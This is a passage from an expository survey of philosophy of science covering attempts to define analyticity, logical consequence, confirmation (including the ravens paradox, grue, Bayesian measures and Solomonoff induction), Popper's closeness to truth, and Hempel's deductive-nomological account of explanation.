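Grice and Strawson (1956), in *In Defense of a Dogma*, pointed out that philosophers largely agree about which sentences to call analytic, even for sentences they haven't seen before. People who had merely memorized a list could not do this, so the word must mark some difference. They also thought that Quine demanded too much by asking for something close to a strict definition that didn't use "synonymous", "necessary", "self-contradictory" or related words. Few expressions could pass that test. For instance, nobody has defined "morally wrong" without using words like "blameworthy", and we don't conclude that the phrase is meaningless.

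Grice and Strawson offered an informal explanation instead. Suppose a neighbour says that his three-year-old understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of mathematical logic. We wouldn't believe him, but if the child explained the theory and answered questions on it, we would have to admit that he was right. Now suppose the neighbour says that his three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means it literally and that the child is not a freak. We wouldn't understand what he meant, and no child he could produce would persuade us that the claim was literally true. Grice and Strawson used this difference between not believing and not understanding to explain logical impossibility, and neither notion belongs to Quine's family of words.

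Grice and Strawson also had an answer on revision. People may one day reject the sentence "All bachelors are unmarried", but if they do so because "bachelor" has acquired a new sense, they have changed a concept, not discovered a married bachelor. To meet the point about evidence, Grice and Strawson suggested that two statements are synonymous if, *given the same assumptions about other statements*, the same experiences confirm or disconfirm them to the same degree. This definition seems to be circular again. Assume that if John is a bachelor, the lamp is on. Seeing the lamp off then counts against "John is a bachelor". It counts against "John is an unmarried man" only if we may already infer "John is a bachelor" from that sentence, which is what the definition was meant to establish. Grice and Strawson did say that they were not defending the suggestion in detail.

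Their main argument is stronger. Quine's failure to find a definition does not show there is no distinction, and the agreement on new cases is good evidence that there is one. But they conceded that a shared mistaken theory could also make philosophers sort sentences alike, and did not claim to have their own definition.

Carnap tried to show that meaning can be investigated scientifically. In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (Carnap 1955), two linguists study a German speaker named Karl. One translates Karl's word "Pferd" as "horse", the other as "horse or unicorn". Because there are no unicorns, both translations apply to exactly the same things. But a linguist can show Karl a picture of a unicorn and ask whether he would call such a thing a "Pferd". His answer is evidence for one translation over the other, so the choice between them is a factual question.

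Carnap defined a word's intension for a speaker, Karl, as the condition a thing must meet for Karl to be willing to apply the word to it. Two expressions are synonymous for Karl if they have the same intension, and a sentence is analytic for him if its intension covers all possible cases. Carnap noted that even familiar words have blurred intensions. Karl can easily tell people from other living animals, but he has probably never decided whether "Mensch" (human being) would apply to a creature halfway between a man and a dog. Carnap thought the concept of intension would also work for a robot. Someone with a detailed enough blueprint of the robot could calculate which objects and descriptions it would apply a word to, without having to question it.

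The unicorn test is hard to dismiss, because a dictionary that translated the German for "unicorn" as "goblin" would plainly be wrong, even though neither creature exists. It works less well as a definition of "analytic". Carnap counted a case as possible if one can describe it without self-contradiction, even if it breaks the laws of nature. The linguist must therefore decide whether a married bachelor is a possible case that Karl would refuse to call a "Junggeselle" or not a possible case at all, and this requires the broad notion of contradiction that Quine had asked someone to explain.

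### Later definitions

Grice and Strawson had allowed that in science it might sometimes be pointless to ask whether people had changed their opinion or their concept, though they could not give an example. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam supplied one in 1962, in "The Analytic and the Synthetic". Physicists before Einstein treated "kinetic energy is ½*mv*²" much like a definition. Relativity replaced the formula with one that gives nearly the same values at low speeds but very different ones near the speed of light. Putnam denied that physicists had simply changed the meaning of the term. He argued that "energy" appears in a cluster of laws, and nobody had singled out one of them as its meaning.

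"Bachelor" is different because people have only one test for it, which is whether someone is an unmarried man. Putnam held that sentences that state the criterion for such a one-criterion word are analytic but trivial. Even this could change if researchers found a neurosis that all bachelors and only bachelors had, because people might start to use it as a second criterion. This account gives a clear reason for treating "bachelor" and "energy" differently, but it gives up most of what the Vienna Circle wanted from analyticity, since the interesting concepts of science rarely have a single criterion.

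In "Analyticity Reconsidered" (1996), Paul Boghossian distinguished two senses of analyticity. In the metaphysical sense, a sentence is analytic if it owes its truth to its meaning alone. Boghossian, like Quine, rejected this notion. Any true sentence is true because it says that something is so and it is so, and our decision to use "Copper is copper" to mean that copper is copper does not make copper identical with itself. In the epistemic sense, a sentence is analytic if grasping its meaning is enough to justify someone in believing it. Boghossian defended this notion, especially for logic. If we fix the meaning of "if" partly by deciding that certain inferences with it are to be valid, then understanding the word may entitle us to make those inferences.

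Timothy Williamson attacked the epistemic version in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), with examples of people who understand a supposedly analytic sentence and reject it. One of them, Peter, thinks that "Every *F* is a *G*" implies that there is at least one *F*. He also believes, because of a conspiracy theory, that foxes do not exist. Peter therefore denies that every vixen is a vixen. He is wrong on both counts, but he is a competent English speaker who knows what "every" and "vixen" mean. A defender can reply that understanding the sentence gives Peter a reason to accept it, but that his other beliefs outweigh this reason. That may be right, but the defender must still explain how understanding provides the reason, and Williamson's examples make it much harder to assume that it does.

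Gillian Russell returned to the metaphysical idea in *Truth in Virtue of Meaning* (2008). She separated several things that philosophers had run together as "meaning", including what a speaker must know to use a word and the condition that fixes what the word refers to. On her account, a sentence is analytic if the conditions that fix the reference of its parts guarantee its truth. "I am here now" is analytic because "I" refers to the speaker, "here" to the speaker's place and "now" to the time of speaking. Yet the speaker could have been somewhere else, so what the sentence says isn't a necessary truth. Speakers can also use a word competently without knowing the condition that fixes its reference, so they may fail to recognize an analytic sentence. Her account makes the concept more exact, but separates it from the necessity and easy knowledge it was supposed to explain.

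### Why logical consequence fared better

Philosophers had more success defining the first of Quine's two classes, the logical truths. In 1936 the Polish logician Alfred Tarski defined what it is for a sentence to follow logically from others. A sentence follows from premises if it is true under every interpretation that makes them true, where an interpretation can change the meaning of any word except the logical ones. "Huginn is black" follows from "All ravens are black" and "Huginn is a raven", because no reading of "raven", "black" and "Huginn" makes the premises true and the conclusion false. "Jack is unmarried" does not follow from "Jack is a bachelor", because "bachelor" could be reinterpreted to mean "husband". A logical truth is a sentence that follows without any premises.

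Logic textbooks state a version of this definition that also varies the objects the language is about, and they use it to prove theorems. The most famous is the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel first proved in 1929. It implies that in standard first-order logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or", "if", "all" and "some", whatever follows from the premises in this sense also has a finite step-by-step proof from them. The definition is fruitful in Carnap's sense because the theorem connects an unlimited range of interpretations with a proof that a person or a machine can check.

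Tarski's definition has a gap much like Carnap's. It requires a list of logical words, and Tarski admitted that he knew no general way to decide which words belong on it. If "bachelor" and "unmarried" were on the list, the inference about Jack would be valid. Quine could have complained that "logical word" is only a heading on a page, but he assumed such a list in his own definition of logical truth. The gap has mattered little, probably because one short list serves every subject and supports theorems about all of them, whereas meaning postulates require a new decision for almost every word.

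### What philosophers accept

In 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked 931 philosophers whether they accepted the analytic–synthetic distinction. Of these, 604 (64.9%) accepted it or leaned towards accepting it, 252 (27.1%) rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it, and 75 gave some other answer. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a larger survey from 2020, which 1,785 philosophers completed. Of the roughly 1,700 who answered this question, 1,064 (62.5%) said yes, 439 (25.8%) said no and 203 (11.9%) gave another answer.

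The second survey covered a wider range of departments, so a fair comparison uses only the 648 respondents from departments like those in the first. Among them, 63.7% said yes to the distinction and 20.7% said no. The share who said no had fallen by more than six points since the first survey, but the share who said yes had not risen, and the share giving another answer, or none, had almost doubled. Only 23% of the philosophers invited in 2020 completed the survey, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

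PhilPapers also asked philosophers to guess what their colleagues thought, and on average they expected an even split. Leaving out other answers, the actual split was 71 to 29 in favour of the analytic–synthetic distinction. Bealer (1998) had written in *Analyticity* that scepticism about the word prevailed, although several prominent philosophers had rejected Quine's arguments. Quine's reputation may have made his conclusion look more popular than it was.

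Most philosophers accept the analytic-synthetic distinction, though nobody has defined it to general satisfaction. The survey asked only whether they accepted it, and a philosopher can accept it because of clear cases, as Grice and Strawson did. Someone who agrees with Boghossian and someone who agrees with Russell would both say yes, though they mean different things by "analytic". People learn the word from examples about bachelors and vixens, then apply it to similar sentences without much disagreement. They disagree about sentences such as those of arithmetic and theoretical physics, which the Vienna Circle most needed to classify and for which a definition would have been most useful.

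Linguists who follow the logician Richard Montague use meaning postulates to record, for example, that to seek something is to try to find it. Taken alone, the postulates might count as "adopted for a narrower use". But these linguists do not need a general account of what makes a sentence analytic. Attempts to give one have stalled, because the epistemic and metaphysical definitions both still have defenders and a textbook could not present either as standard.

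## Confirmation and closeness to truth, 1945 to the present

When Hempel gave up on a criterion of meaning, he recommended asking how well the evidence confirms a theory. He had already tried to define confirmation in 1945. Popper doubted that scientists should aim for probable theories. He wanted to say that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, and in 1963 he published a definition of closeness to truth. Critics refuted both definitions, and many later proposals share the problem that their results depend on the choice of language.

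### Hempel's definition and the ravens

Scientists usually agree about whether an experimental result supports a hypothesis. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, compared this kind of judgment with deduction, which people also do without consulting rules. Logicians had written down rules for valid deduction, but nobody had done so for confirmation.

Section 1 gave Hempel's proof that three plausible conditions together let any evidence confirm any hypothesis. In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, Hempel (1945) avoided this result by rejecting the condition that evidence for a hypothesis also confirms every stronger one. He also required that consistent evidence never confirm two hypotheses that contradict each other. This seems too strict, because the failure of antibiotics to cure an infection supports each of several incompatible viral diagnoses.

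Hempel's definition uses only deductive logic. Evidence confirms a hypothesis if it entails the hypothesis as restricted to the objects mentioned in the evidence. Restricted to a bird called Ada, "All swans are white" becomes "If Ada is a swan, then Ada is white." The report "Ada is a white swan" entails this, so it confirms the hypothesis. The report also confirms whatever follows from the hypothesis, including that the next swan will be white.

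"All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "Everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A green apple is neither black nor a raven, so it confirms the second sentence and therefore the first. Under Hempel's definition, any object that isn't a raven confirms that all ravens are black. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman joked about the prospects for indoor ornithology, since the definition would let someone gather evidence about ravens without going outside to look at any.

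Hempel accepted the result and tried to explain why it looks wrong. As *The Paradox of Confirmation* (2006) recounts, he thought that we tacitly add what we already know to the evidence. If we know that an object is an apple before we check its colour, we learn nothing about ravens from its colour. But if we know only that an object isn't black, it might be a raven, so the hypothesis passes a small test when we find that it's an apple. This is persuasive, but Hempel's definition cannot express how much weaker this test is than looking at a raven.

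The definition also excludes too much. Newton's law of gravitation is about masses, distances and forces, while an astronomer's report may describe spots on a telescopic image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) points out that Hempel's definition makes a report irrelevant to a hypothesis when the two share no such terms. Yet telescopic sightings were crucial evidence for Newton's law.

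### Carnap's degree of confirmation

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the book that defines explication, Carnap proposed a function that gives the numerical degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. He had already outlined the definition and its main results in *On Inductive Logic* (1945).

The function assigns initial weights to state-descriptions, the complete descriptions of how things might be that section 3 introduced. Take four ravens and the single predicate "black", which give sixteen state-descriptions. Carnap grouped together those that agree on how many ravens are black. He gave every group the same weight and divided it equally among the group's members:

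| Number of black ravens | State-descriptions in the group | Weight of the group | Weight of each state-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/5 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Suppose we have seen three of the ravens and all were black. Only two state-descriptions fit: either the fourth raven is black too, which has weight 1/5, or it alone is not, which has weight 1/20. The degree of confirmation that the fourth raven is black is therefore

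(1/5) ÷ (1/5 + 1/20) = 4/5.

The probability was 1/2 before the observations. If Carnap had given all sixteen state-descriptions equal weight, it would have stayed at 1/2 whatever we observed, which would make learning from experience impossible.

After we have seen *s* ravens, all black, the degree of confirmation that the next one is black is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + 2). For the law that all *N* ravens in the domain are black, it is (*s* + 1)/(*N* + 1). After a thousand black ravens in a domain of a million, the degree of confirmation is 99.9% for the next raven being black but only 0.1% for the law. The law's degree of confirmation approaches zero as *N* grows, and in an infinite domain it is exactly zero, however many black ravens we have seen.

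Carnap replied that an engineer who calls a law reliable is betting only that this bridge won't be an exception, not that the law holds everywhere in the universe. He therefore measured a law's reliability by the degree of confirmation of its next instance. That is a reasonable account of what engineers need, but it doesn't accommodate a physicist who thinks a law might well be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka and others later suggested ways to avoid giving universal laws zero confirmation.

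A harder problem is that the numbers depend on the vocabulary. If we add the predicate "large" to the language but observe nothing about size, Carnap's formula for the next raven gives 5/7 instead of 4/5, even though the ravens and our observations of them are unchanged.

Carnap acknowledged that degrees of confirmation are relative to a language, and he never claimed that his function was perfect. In 1952 he replaced it with a family of functions that differ in how quickly observations outweigh the initial weights. After three black ravens, one of these functions gives a probability of 4/5 that the next raven is black, and another gives 8/13. At the time he compared choosing among them to choosing a saw or a car, so logic alone no longer determined the probability.

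### Grue

Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) raised a deeper problem. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before some future date (say, 2100) and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are green, so they are also grue. Under Hempel's definition, they confirm "All emeralds are grue" as well as "All emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, those that people first examine in 2100 or later will be blue.

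No purely syntactic definition can avoid this, because such a definition depends only on the form of sentences. Replacing "green" with "grue" throughout the evidence and the hypothesis leaves their form unchanged, so the degree of confirmation must also stay the same. Carnap's function has the same problem. Suppose that emeralds can only be green or blue, and that we examine three before 2100 and a fourth afterwards. If the language has the predicate "green", three green emeralds confirm to degree 4/5 that the fourth is green. If it has "grue" instead, the same three emeralds confirm to degree 4/5 that the fourth is grue, and therefore blue.

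Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words the speaker starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to ban it. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, and bleen otherwise".

Carnap answered that inductive logic should start from purely qualitative predicates such as "green". Everyone does this in practice, but logical form doesn't determine which properties are qualitative, so it requires judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that attempts to rule out unnatural predicates on principled grounds have had little success. A sudden change at a threshold doesn't by itself make a property unnatural, since water also changes abruptly at 0 °C.

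### Bayesian confirmation

Much of the later work defines confirmation in terms of probability. Evidence *e* confirms hypothesis *h* if *h* is more probable given *e* than it was before. Philosophers call this approach Bayesian, after Bayes's theorem, and usually interpret the probabilities as a rational person's degrees of belief. Evidence can confirm a hypothesis that remains improbable, as when a positive test raises the probability of a very rare disease.

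This approach handles the ravens well. If a hypothesis entails a test result, observing that result divides the hypothesis's probability by the result's prior probability. Suppose we are 90% sure that the next raven will be black. Seeing that it is black multiplies the probability that all ravens are black by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If we instead pick a random object that isn't black, we are almost certain beforehand that it won't be a raven, so the multiplier is barely above 1. A green apple therefore confirms the hypothesis, but by a negligible amount.

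Grue is a harder problem, and Sprenger lists it among the paradoxes that affect Bayesian accounts as well as Hempel's. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" both entail that any emerald we examine before 2100 will be green. Each green emerald we examine before then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If "All emeralds are green" is more probable in 2099, it was more probable by the same ratio at the start, and the axioms of probability don't require anyone to start with that ratio.

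Bayesians also disagree about how to measure the strength of evidence. Suppose a medical test raises the probability of a disease from 1% to 10%, and a witness raises the probability of a suspect's guilt from 50% to 80%. Four measures give these results:

| Measure | Medical test | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| Final probability minus initial probability | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Final probability divided by initial probability | 10 | 1.6 |
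| Likelihood ratio: probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false | 11 | 4 |
| Share of the initial distance to certainty that the evidence covers | 0.09 | 0.60 |

The witness is stronger evidence on the two measures based on subtraction, and the test is stronger on the two ratios. Many philosophers think there are compelling objections to dividing the final probability by the initial one, but the other three measures all have defenders. Some philosophers accept several measures, for different purposes.

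### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to fix the initial probabilities, and AI alignment researchers later cited his proposal as a success. His method represents the observations as a string of 0s and 1s and uses a universal computer, which can run any program. A program that is *n* digits long has the weight 1/2ⁿ. The initial probability of a string is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with that string, leaving out any program that only adds digits to a shorter program already counted. The method predicts the next digit by comparing the total for the string followed by 0 with the total for the string followed by 1. Shorter programs weigh more, so simple patterns start with higher probabilities.

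If some computable rule generates the data, Solomonoff's predictions converge on the right ones. Putnam showed in 1963 that Carnap's function lacks this guarantee. In a simple version of his argument, we calculate the function's prediction for each new object and then choose the opposite outcome. The resulting sequence follows a computable rule, but the function never gives the actual next outcome a probability above 1/2. The argument does not apply to Solomonoff's method because no program can calculate its probabilities exactly, which also means that people can only approximate it.

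The length of a program depends on the computer. If one universal computer needs an extra program of *c* digits to imitate another, the probability it assigns to any string is at least 1/2ᶜ times the other's. Since *c* is the same for every string, enough data will outweigh the difference. But if *c* is 1,000, the two computers' probabilities can differ by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. For any finite set of observations, someone could design a universal computer on which a very short program prints those observations followed by any others, including reports of blue emeralds.

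Defenders reply that ordinary programming languages can imitate one another with fairly short programs. This is true and makes the method more plausible, but preferring ordinary languages is the same kind of judgement as preferring "green" to "grue". Solomonoff replaced the choice of predicates with a choice of computer, and his mathematics doesn't determine which computer is right.

Hempel and Carnap wanted to define evidential support by logic alone, and few people still expect that to be possible. Spohn writes that philosophers have despaired of constructing a qualitative theory of confirmation. But the Bayesian definition is useful to anyone who already has probabilities. Doctors, for example, use likelihood ratios to describe how informative a test is. The grade for confirmation is therefore "adopted for a narrower use". The existence of rival measures of confirmation is a reason to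 grade it "stalled" instead, but they differ only in how strongly they say evidence confirms a hypothesis, not in whether it does.

### Popper's definition of closeness to truth

Popper thought scientists should prefer bold theories, which say a great deal and are therefore less likely to be true. He also expected most theories to turn out false, so he needed another way to describe progress. He wanted to be able to say "with a good conscience" that Einstein's theory of gravity is not true but is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's (Popper 1972, quoted in Johansson 2016, *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*).

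Simple cases suggest that the idea of closeness to truth makes sense. The solar system has eight planets, so "There are nine planets" is false, but it is closer to the truth than "There are nine billion planets".

Popper called the set of a theory's true consequences its truth content, and the set of its false consequences its falsity content. Theory *A* is closer to the truth than theory *B* if:

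- every true consequence of *B* is also a consequence of *A*;
- every false consequence of *A* is also a consequence of *B*; and
- either *A* has a true consequence that *B* lacks, or *B* has a false consequence that *A* lacks.

The definition works well for true theories. "There are eight planets" is closer to the truth than "There are between seven and nine planets", because it entails everything the vaguer theory does and more.

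But in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. *Popper on Truthlikeness* (Oddie 1986) reports that Hempel had proved a slightly more restricted version in 1970 but never published it. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani 2022) gives the proof in two parts. Suppose *A* and *B* are both false, and *A* is closer to the truth than *B*. Since *A* is false, it has at least one false consequence, *f*.

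1. Suppose *A* has a true consequence *a* that *B* lacks. *A* entails both *a* and *f*, so it entails "*a* and *f*", which is false because *f* is. Every false consequence of *A* is also a consequence of *B*, so *B* entails "*a* and *f*" and therefore *a*. This contradicts the assumption that *B* lacks *a*.
2. Suppose instead that *B* has a false consequence *g* that *A* lacks. The statement "If *f* then *g*" is true because *f* is false, and *B* entails it because *B* entails *g*. Every true consequence of *B* is also a consequence of *A*, so *A* entails "If *f* then *g*". *A* also entails *f*, so it entails *g*. This contradicts the assumption that *A* lacks *g*.

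The planets illustrate the first part. "There are nine planets" entails the truth that there are fewer than a hundred, which "There are nine billion planets" does not. But the nine-planet theory also entails a falsehood that the other does not: "There are fewer than a hundred planets, and there are exactly nine." Whenever a false theory gains a truth, it gains a falsehood too. The definition therefore cannot rank Einstein's theory above Newton's if both are false, which is the comparison Popper wanted to make.

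Popper was tempted to compare theories by their truth content alone. On that measure, a false theory gets closer to the truth whenever it is made logically stronger, even by adding nonsense. "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "There are nine planets".

### Distance measures

Tichý and Risto Hilpinen separately suggested comparing possible situations instead of consequences. In Tichý's example, the weather is either hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, which gives eight possibilities. Suppose it is in fact hot, rainy and windy. The description "cold, rainy and windy" has one error and "cold, dry and still" has three, so the first is closer to the truth.

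Many statements leave several possibilities open, and it is less clear how to score them. One proposal averages the number of mistakes across the possibilities a statement allows. If the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy, "hot and rainy" allows either no mistakes or one, so it scores 0.5. "Hot, rainy and still" scores 1, and a statement that allows all eight possibilities scores 1.5. A false but informative statement can therefore count as closer to the truth than a true but uninformative one, which Popper's definition did not allow.

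But averaging also gives strange results. "It is hot or dry" is true and more informative than "It is hot, dry or windy", yet it counts as further from the whole truth, scoring 1.5 against about 1.43. The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto avoided this by averaging two numbers, the fewest mistakes that a statement allows and the sum of the mistakes over all the possibilities it leaves open. On this measure, though, "cold and dry" scores 3.5 and "cold, dry and still" scores 3, so adding a third mistake brings the statement closer to the truth.

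The two sides also disagree about what counts as a failure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), Tichý tested definitions against intuitive judgements about cases, while Popper and Miller gave more weight to general principles, such as the principle that the stronger of two truths is always closer to the whole truth. That principle has plausible counterexamples. "There are eight planets or twenty" is stronger than "There are eight planets, or between ten and twenty", but it hardly seems closer to the truth.

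### Miller's objection

Miller's best-known objection applies to every measure that counts mistakes. Call the weather *Minnesotan* if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *Arizonan* if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The words "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" can describe all eight possibilities just as completely as the original three. The true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. But the ranking of the false theories is reversed:

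| Theory | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | The theory in the new vocabulary | Mistakes about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

As with "grue", objecting that the new words are artificial combinations of the old ones doesn't help, because someone who started with the new words would define "rainy" as "either hot and Minnesotan, or cold and not Minnesotan".

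One reply is that some properties are more basic than others, and that science can discover which ones. This may well be true of rain, but it is harder to apply to theories in physics, since physicists can formulate classical mechanics with either mass and position or mass and momentum as its basic concepts. Tichý replied instead that the two vocabularies don't express the same possibilities, because what a possibility is depends partly on which others are close to it. This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback, because two groups of weather researchers could respond to the same evidence with corresponding theories, and one group would be close to the truth while the other was far from it.

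Other philosophers kept Popper's approach but counted only some of a theory's consequences. This blocks the 1974 proof, but their criteria for which consequences count also depend on the choice of language.

Johansson complains that closeness to truth is largely absent from contemporary philosophy, but specialists still work on it. They have published new versions of all three approaches, based on content, relevant consequences and likeness. None of them is standard, so the outcome is "stalled".

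## Hempel's account of scientific explanation, from 1948

Three years after publishing his definition of confirmation, Hempel tried to define explanation. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), he and Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from laws of nature and the conditions in which it happened. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological account, from *nomos*, Greek for "law".

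If someone puts a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. It drops because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. The heat then reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass did. The explanation combines facts about the case (a glass tube partly full of mercury goes into hot water) with laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. From these we can deduce that the mercury will drop and then rise.

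Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions:

1. The description of the event follows logically from the explanation.
2. The explanation contains general laws, and the deduction needs them.
3. Experiment or observation could test the explanation, at least in principle.
4. Everything in the explanation is true.

Hempel and Oppenheim also argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in whether we already know that the event happened. They therefore considered an explanation incomplete unless it would have let us predict the event. By this standard, "The car overturned because a tyre burst" is incomplete, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

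### The formal definition

Hempel and Oppenheim also wrote an exact definition for a simple artificial language. It has names for things, words for their properties and relations, and logical words such as "not", "or" and "all". It has no numbers, so it can't express most laws of physics, but they found that even this simple case raised difficult problems. Let *E* describe the event, *C* the particular conditions and *T* the theory. *T* and *C* explain *E* if:

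- *T* is a true general theory and *C* is a true statement about particular things;
- *E* follows logically from *T* and *C* together; and
- someone could in principle establish *C* without also establishing *E* or refuting *T*.

To establish a statement here means to find simple facts that entail it, such as "This is metal" or "That is not a mountain".

Without the third clause, any law would explain any fact. Let *T* be "All metals conduct heat", let *E* be "Mount Everest is snow-capped", and let *C* be "If it is true that the Eiffel Tower conducts heat if it is metal, then Mount Everest is snow-capped". *C* is true because Everest is snow-capped. *T* implies that the Eiffel Tower conducts heat if it is metal, so *T* and *C* together imply *E*. The third clause blocks this because *C* can be established only by looking at Everest or by finding that the tower is metal but doesn't conduct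 heat, which would refute *T*.

The definition covers only explanations of particular events, not of laws. Deducing Kepler's laws of planetary motion from Newton's laws explains them, but deducing them from "Kepler's laws and Boyle's law of gases are both true" explains nothing. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in a footnote that they could not say what the difference was.

They also needed to distinguish laws from statements that are true by accident, so they required a basic law to be true, to hold everywhere, and to use only purely qualitative words, a category that "grue" had made hard to define. The American philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, compares "No sphere of enriched uranium has a mass above 100,000 kg" with the same statement about gold. Both have the same form and are probably true, but the first is a law because that much uranium would explode, while the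 second is true only because nobody has made such a sphere.

### The 1961 proof and the repairs

The third clause requires only that someone *could* establish *C*, even if the statements that would establish it are false. Kaplan, whose counterexamples to Carnap's last criterion appeared in section 2, showed in *Explanation Revisited* (1961) that this makes the clause almost useless. Suppose a lump of salt dissolves in water. Let *T* be "All sugar dissolves in water" and let *C* be "This lump is sugar or it dissolves in water". *C* is true, and *T* and *C* together entail that the lump dissolves. If we found that the lump was sugar, we could establish *C* without watching it dissolve. So under the 1948 definition, a law about sugar explains why this lump of salt dissolves.

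Eberle, Kaplan and Montague (1961), in *Hempel and Oppenheim on Explanation*, proved more general results of this kind, which connect almost any theory with almost any particular fact. Salmon works through one of their constructions, which we can adapt to Everest. First replace "All metals conduct heat" with a weaker theory that follows from it:

*T′*: For any two things, either the first conducts heat if it is metal, or the second is snow-capped if it is a mountain.

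For *C*, take "If the Eiffel Tower conducts heat if it is metal, or Everest is not a mountain, then Everest is snow-capped."

1. Apply *T′* to the tower and Everest. If the tower conducts heat if it is metal, then by *C* Everest is snow-capped.
2. Otherwise, Everest is snow-capped if it is a mountain. If it is not a mountain, *C* again implies that it is snow-capped. *E* therefore follows in every case.
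3. We could establish *C* without looking for snow by finding that Everest is a mountain and that the tower is metal but doesn't conduct heat. This would refute the original law, but not *T′*, which would still be true if every mountain were snow-capped.

Salmon remarks that one could similarly start from an economic law about the value of money and derive a theory that "explains" the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger.

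Kaplan's repair requires *C* to be a list of simple facts that are actually true. In the sugar example, the true facts include that the lump is salt and that it is white, and no law about sugar lets us deduce from these that it dissolves. Kaplan also breaks *E* into parts and explains each one separately, so that no part follows from *C* alone.

In 1963 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim kept the 1948 definition and added a condition. When *C* is rewritten as a series of "or" statements joined by "and", none of the "or" statements may follow from *E*. This excludes "This lump is sugar or it dissolves in water", which follows from "It dissolves in water". But *Kim on Deductive Explanation* (1970) showed that the amended definition is open to a very similar trivialization.

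Salmon regarded the 1961 result as a technical defect that technical work could fix. That seems right, but Kaplan's definition would still accept some very bad explanations, because the more serious objections are to the original idea that deducing something from laws is enough to explain it.

### Counterexamples

Salmon collects the counterexamples that became standard in the 1960s. In one, which he credits to Sylvain Bromberger, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, we can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, and this deduction explains the shadow's length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, but that doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. Hempel and Oppenheim had assumed that the direction of a deduction doesn't matter as long as its premises meet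 their conditions.

Requiring causes to come first would not be enough. A barometer falls before a storm. If a storm always followed, we could predict it from the barometer, but the barometer's fall would not explain the storm, because low air pressure causes both. This contradicts the assumption that whatever lets us predict an event would also explain it. By 1965 Hempel considered that assumption an open question, but he still denied that explanations had to be causal.

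A man named John Jones takes his wife's birth control pills for a year and does not become pregnant. We can deduce this result from the true generalization that no man who takes the pills becomes pregnant and the fact that Jones took them. The second condition requires only that the deduction use a law, on the assumption that the law will be relevant. But the pills are irrelevant here, because Jones would not have become pregnant without them either.

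The case of paresis challenges the requirement that an explanation make the event predictable. Paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, so doctors explain a case of it by citing the syphilis. But only about 25% of untreated patients develop it, so a doctor who knows that a patient has untreated syphilis should still predict that paresis will not follow.

Hempel and Oppenheim could have called this explanation incomplete, like the burst tyre. The paresis example is more damaging to the statistical account Hempel published in 1962, under which an explanation could make an event highly probable instead of certain. For example, a patient recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, and most patients who take it recover quickly. But if his strain resists penicillin, the same kind of argument shows he probably won't recover. Hempel therefore required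 explanations to use the most specific relevant information available. This requirement doesn't help with paresis if 25% is the highest probability anyone can find.

In section 1, a departure from ordinary judgement was acceptable if it brought some benefit. Accepting that the length of a shadow explains the height of a flagpole brings no benefit. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) treats it as well known that Hempel's account has problems because it leaves out causality.

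### The successors

Salmon proposed around 1970 that an explanation should list the factors that change an event's probability, whether or not they make it high. Factor *A* is statistically relevant to *B* within a group if *B* has a different probability among members with *A* than in the whole group. Syphilis passes this test because it raises the probability of paresis from zero to 25%. The pills fail because no man becomes pregnant whether or not he takes them. The barometer fails too, because its reading doesn't change the probability of a storm once we know the air pressure.

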